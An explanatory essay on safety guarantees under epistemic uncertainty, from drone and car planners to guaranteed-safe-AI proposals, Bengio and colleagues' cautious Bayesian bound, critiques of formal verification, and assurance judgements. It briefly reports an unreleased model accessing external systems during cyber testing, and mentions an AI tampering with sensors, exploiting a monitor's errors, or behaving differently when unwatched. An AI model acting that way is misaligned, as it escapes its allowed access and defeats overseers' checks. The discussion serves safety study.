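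Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the drone's flight around each. When people walked straight to a known goal, the adaptive planner did about as well as planners with $\beta$ fixed at 10 or 0.05. When people avoided a coffee spill that was missing from the model, the adaptive planner generally kept a greater distance than the others and reached its destination sooner. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, it kept a similar distance to the others but was several seconds faster.

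The guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. Fisac and colleagues allow a collision probability of 1%, but to save computing time they check it separately at each moment instead of over the whole flight. If ten moments each have a probability of 1%, the probability for the flight could be between 1% and 10%. They acknowledge that this method tends to underestimate the risk, and rely on constant replanning to correct it. The predictions also cover only the actions in the model, which are standing still and walking at about one metre per second, so even the widest prediction leaves out someone who runs.

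### When caution stops the machine

A worst-case planner that allowed for every walking path would have left the drone in the experiment almost nowhere to fly. The room was 3.66 metres square. A person in the middle could reach any corner in 2.6 seconds, while the drone, at its top speed of 0.25 metres per second, would cover 65 centimetres. A plan much longer than 2.6 seconds could rule out a collision only if the drone stayed above head height or the planner could count on the person to make room.

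In a dense crowd, a robot may find every path unsafe and stop, which Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named the *freezing robot problem* in 2010. They argued that better predictions of each person wouldn't solve it, because a planner will still find no way through if it ignores how people in a crowd make room for one another. A robot that relies on this cooperation can keep moving, but it then depends on another assumption about human behaviour. Fisac and colleagues deliberately assumed instead that the person doesn't react to the drone.

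Stopping isn't always safe. A factory robot can usually stop without harm, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard, and an aeroplane has to keep flying. These machines need a fallback that still works after a failure, such as a route to the hard shoulder or a second flight computer, and this takes much more verification than a brake.

Caution also has drawbacks when nothing goes wrong. The 79-metre gap in the Mobileye example equals 2.6 seconds, and in heavy traffic other cars will move into it, so the car has to slow down repeatedly to restore the distance. If the car's builders can show that its brakes always achieve at least 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the required gap falls to 39 metres under the same worst-case rule.

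Without such evidence, someone has to decide how much risk to accept so that the machine can do its job. Fisac and colleagues leave this choice to the system's designers or operators. A 1% chance of touching someone may be tolerable for the drone they flew, which weighs less than 30 grams, but it would be far too high for a car.

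## Do proposed safety guarantees for advanced AI avoid the problem?

An engineer can list most of the ways a drone or car might hurt someone. A general-purpose AI system that writes software, places orders and advises people could do harm in far more ways, and nobody has a complete list. Some researchers still want such systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

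*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components that a safety guarantee needs. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

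Suppose an AI system runs a town's water supply and adds 400 grams of chlorine an hour. The specification allows at most 4 grams per cubic metre. In the world model, the residents' water use can vary in any way between 100 and 300 cubic metres an hour. The concentration is then at most 400/100 = 4 grams per cubic metre, so the verifier can prove that the system is safe. But if a contractor closes a main and the flow falls to 50 cubic metres an hour, the concentration rises to 8 grams per cubic metre. The proof is still valid, but it relies on a world model in which the flow never falls below 100 cubic metres an hour.

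Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to include both Bayesian uncertainty, which has probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which doesn't. A model can contain a set of possible human behaviours, like the range of water use, without forecasting what people will do. More generally, the model can be a credal set (a set of probability distributions), and the verifier has to show that the specification holds under every distribution in it. But the set can still be too small, in which case a proof that harm is very improbable within the model offers little assurance, as with the flawed risk report.

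Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system in operation and switching to a backup if the world model proves wrong. In the town, a flow meter could stop the chlorine whenever the flow drops below 100 cubic metres. However, *Science of Safe AI* notes that such monitoring lacks ground truth while the system is running. If the meter reads 20% too high, a true flow of 85 cubic metres appears as 102, and the concentration reaches 4.7 grams per cubic metre without triggering the shutoff.

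The specification also has epistemic uncertainty, because people may disagree about what counts as harm or forget to mention some harms. One proposal is to write the specification in ordinary language and keep a probability distribution over its possible interpretations. This protects against committing to a wrong interpretation too early, provided the right one is among those considered.

The verifier is the easiest component to trust when it produces a formal proof, because a small program can check each step. But formal verification is hard to scale to large AI systems, and it often can't handle properties such as "looks like a pedestrian", which nobody can write as a formula. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore describe several levels of verification, from no quantitative guarantee up to formal proof. At the levels where a computer only estimates the probability of harm, the error in that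 estimate is another source of epistemic uncertainty.

### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

A verifier could also work with many world models at once. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a list of theories, each assigning probabilities to observations and to the harm an action might cause. Bayes' rule updates the prior weight $P(i)$ of theory $i$ to $P(i \mid D)$ given the data $D$.

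Suppose the AI in charge of the water supply proposes raising the pressure overnight, which might burst a main. Four theories about the pipes are still possible.

| Theory | Weight after the data | Probability of a burst |
|---|---|---|
| The pipes are sound | 90% | 0.1% |
| Some joints are weak | 8% | 2% |
| The main is corroded | 1.5% | 30% |
| The main is already cracked | 0.5% | 80% |

The weighted average is 1.1%. If the town accepts risks of up to 5%, a verifier that uses the average will allow the action, although the actual risk is 30% if the main is corroded.

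Bengio and colleagues propose a more cautious rule. The verifier ranks the theories from most to least plausible, and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories gives. Let $I_\alpha$ be the set of theories it keeps, $i^*$ the true theory and $H$ the event of harm. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

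$$P(H \mid D, i^*) \le \max_{i \in I_\alpha} P(H \mid D, i)$$

for every action and at every moment. The observations don't have to be independent.

The proof limits how far misleading data can reduce the true theory's weight. Let $z$ be the next observation and $P_j(z)$ the probability that theory $j$ gives it. Averaged over what the true theory predicts, the inverse of its new weight is

$$\sum_z P_{i^*}(z)\,\frac{\sum_j P(j \mid D)\,P_j(z)}{P(i^* \mid D)\,P_{i^*}(z)} \le \frac{1}{P(i^* \mid D)},$$

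because $P_{i^*}(z)$ cancels and the remaining probabilities add up to at most one. The inverse therefore doesn't grow on average. By an extension of Markov's inequality to whole sequences, the chance that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's weight thus never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$. This is more than $\alpha$, so the verifier never discards the true theory.

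If the four theories about the pipes started with equal weights of 1/4, the choice of $\alpha$ has the following effect.

| $\alpha$ | Theories kept | Bound on the probability of a burst | Chance of ever discarding the true theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Sound | 0.1% | At most 40% |
| 0.05 | Sound, weak joints | 2% | At most 20% |
| 0.01 | All but the cracked main | 30% | At most 4% |
| 0.001 | All four | 80% | At most 0.4% |

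Each theory gives a probability of harm, and the verifier uses the highest one, like the engineer who allowed for the camera's largest offset but not for the largest possible noise. The Bayesian weights only determine which theories the verifier may ignore.

If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a simpler rule eventually avoids underestimating the probability of harm. The verifier multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm under that theory, then uses the theory with the largest product, which in the example is the corroded main. Once the true theory has the largest weight, the chosen theory must give at least as high a probability of harm as the true one, because its product is at least as large and its weight is no larger. But the theorem doesn't establish how much data this takes, and an AI's observations are rarely independent because its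 own actions affect them.

Rare events make learning slow under either rule. Suppose pipes burst once in a million pumping cycles and a rival theory puts the rate at once in 100,000. Reducing the rival's weight by a factor of 100, relative to the true theory, takes about 690,000 cycles on average. If two theories differ only about an action that nobody has tried, the existing data can't distinguish them. The cautious rule at least takes both into account if their weights are large enough.

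### What the bound assumes

The true theory must be on the list with a prior weight above zero, because Bayes' rule can't raise a weight of zero. A longer list is more likely to include it but gives each theory less prior weight. With a million equally weighted theories and a $\delta$ of 1%, $\alpha$ has to be below one in 100 million. The verifier must then account for some theories that the data have almost ruled out, and one of them may well predict disaster.

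If the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the weight settles on the theories closest to it. Bengio and colleagues measure closeness by how well a theory predicts the observations, and a theory can predict those well while being badly wrong about harm. For example, a list of theories that leaves out corroded pipes could fit years of ordinary pressure readings. $\delta$ doesn't include the chance that the true theory is missing, just as it doesn't include the chance that SafeOpt's assumption about the unknown function is false.

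The data can also record harm incorrectly. One theory might define harm as a burst main, and another as a burst that the sensors report. As long as the sensors work, both theories make the same predictions, so the evidence can't favour either. With a small enough $\alpha$, the verifier is likely to keep both. Bengio and colleagues suggest that if the theory about real bursts also counts tampering with the sensors as harm, an AI could try to avoid even the first instance of tampering.

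They tested the rule in a simulated game with ten possible actions. Each action had ten yes-or-no features, and an unknown pattern, one of 1,024 possibilities, determined which features counted toward its average reward. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. The program drew the true pattern at random from the 1,024, and the agent gave them all equal prior weight, so the assumption about the true theory held exactly.

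Even so, the results over 10,000 episodes were mixed. With $\alpha$ near zero, the verifier rejected almost every action, which kept explosions rare but also yielded little reward. With $\alpha$ near one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the rule performed about as well as averaging over the theories. For larger values of $\alpha$, the bound held more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. When an action's true probability of harm was 50%, the bound was usually too low.

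Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as the first of six open problems, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it. Three others are about computation: estimating the weights, finding the most cautious plausible theory quickly enough, and working with partial theories, since a full theory of the world is too large to handle. Another is how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into an event with a probability. The last is that a neural network would probably estimate the bound, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

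### Can a proof cover the physical world?

Critics doubt that formal guarantees can cover much outside a computer. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and rules, while models of the world are approximations. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. If proofs had eliminated the software risk, about 40% of missions would still have failed.

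Living things are much harder to model. To prove that a DNA synthesiser can't make anything harmful, Dickson says, someone would have to simulate how a new virus affects a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need data on the body's initial state, and mapping one millionth of a brain produced 1.4 petabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly argues that the biology required is far beyond the state of the art.

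One commenter on Dickson's post found this unfair because the actual proposal was narrower. Proving that a synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a body. Such a proof gives a worst-case guarantee for the listed pathogens but doesn't cover new ones. Dickson also notes that buyers can't easily tell whether their machine matches the one in the proof, so inspectors would have to keep checking the hardware.

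Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, defended the idea in the comments on Dickson's post. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms, but argued that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable instead of having to verify arbitrary ones. He also thinks that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineering disciplines already have formal models based on them. His main goal is to protect infrastructure, for example by proving that a chip can't leak its cryptographic keys to a specified class of attackers.

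Another commenter accepted that a program could carry a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions. But a proof that the program won't trigger an unknown fault in someone else's database would have to describe every system the program might affect. Participants also disagreed about physics. One argued that someone who knew only the fundamental laws could not predict the forms that ice takes under pressure, and that engineers rely on measurements at a higher level. On this point the critics have the better case in practice, even if the fundamental laws are complete, because nobody can calculate a town's behaviour from them.

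Defenders of guaranteed safe AI also reply that a guarantee can bound the probability of harm without promising zero failures. This is true, but a bound that assumes random inputs offers little protection against an adversary. If one input in a billion makes a system fail, random use will rarely produce it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Dickson therefore thinks the threats of greatest concern require guarantees close to certainty.

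In a separate forum discussion about cars that provably don't cause accidents, a machine-learning researcher described statistical uncertainty as a solved problem for inputs like those in the training data. The remaining problem, the researcher said, is that nobody can guarantee that a network represents new objects differently from familiar ones. "Solved" is too strong for very small probabilities, as the German highway data showed, but the point about new objects agrees with the experiments on ensembles. The researcher suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far developers can reduce the assumptions. The person who had proposed such cars accepted the name, but still defended the narrower claim that a car can provably avoid causing accidents if its stated assumptions hold.

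### Deciding without a guarantee

Companies already have to decide whether to train and release advanced systems without such a guarantee. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI tightened network access, permissions and the sandboxes that isolate its models. It could take these steps without estimating the probability that a model will get out again, but to resume the run it has to judge that the new barriers are strong enough.

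*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that the people who make such judgements should show that they understand them. An assurance case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Time pressure and AI-generated documents weaken that evidence, because a document can now look coherent even if nobody understood it.

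Their method requires a written justification, called an understanding basis. The argument must be internally consistent and supported by facts. Whoever writes it must explain any conflict with outside sources and identify "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are untrue but close enough to the truth for the decision at hand. A Gaussian error model, for example, may be close enough for combining two sensors but not for supporting a failure probability of one in a billion.

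The decision-maker then writes a personal statement, supported by evidence that she can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. She must also list what she doesn't understand and say whether it matters. If a company wants an AI agent to write code for its robots, her list might include how the agent behaves when it can tell that nobody is checking its work.

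Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company of this kind, and on the argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that superhuman AI would kill everyone. When epistemic uncertainty is low, the supporting facts can be direct measurements of the system, but when it is extreme, they may have to be theoretical arguments. The method shows auditors where knowledge is missing, so they can object to a decision that depends on that gap. It doesn't turn the gap into a probability or specify a worst case.

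The trial showed that the documents can be written and that writing them led to changes in the decision, the system and the safety argument. But Barrett and colleagues didn't give their tests of personal understanding to any decision-maker, so there is no evidence yet that people who pass make better decisions. They also found that companies buying frontier AI would benefit from safety cases for the underlying models, which developers don't currently provide. Without a safety case for the coding agent's underlying model, the robotics company would have to list much of the agent's behaviour among the things it doesn't understand.
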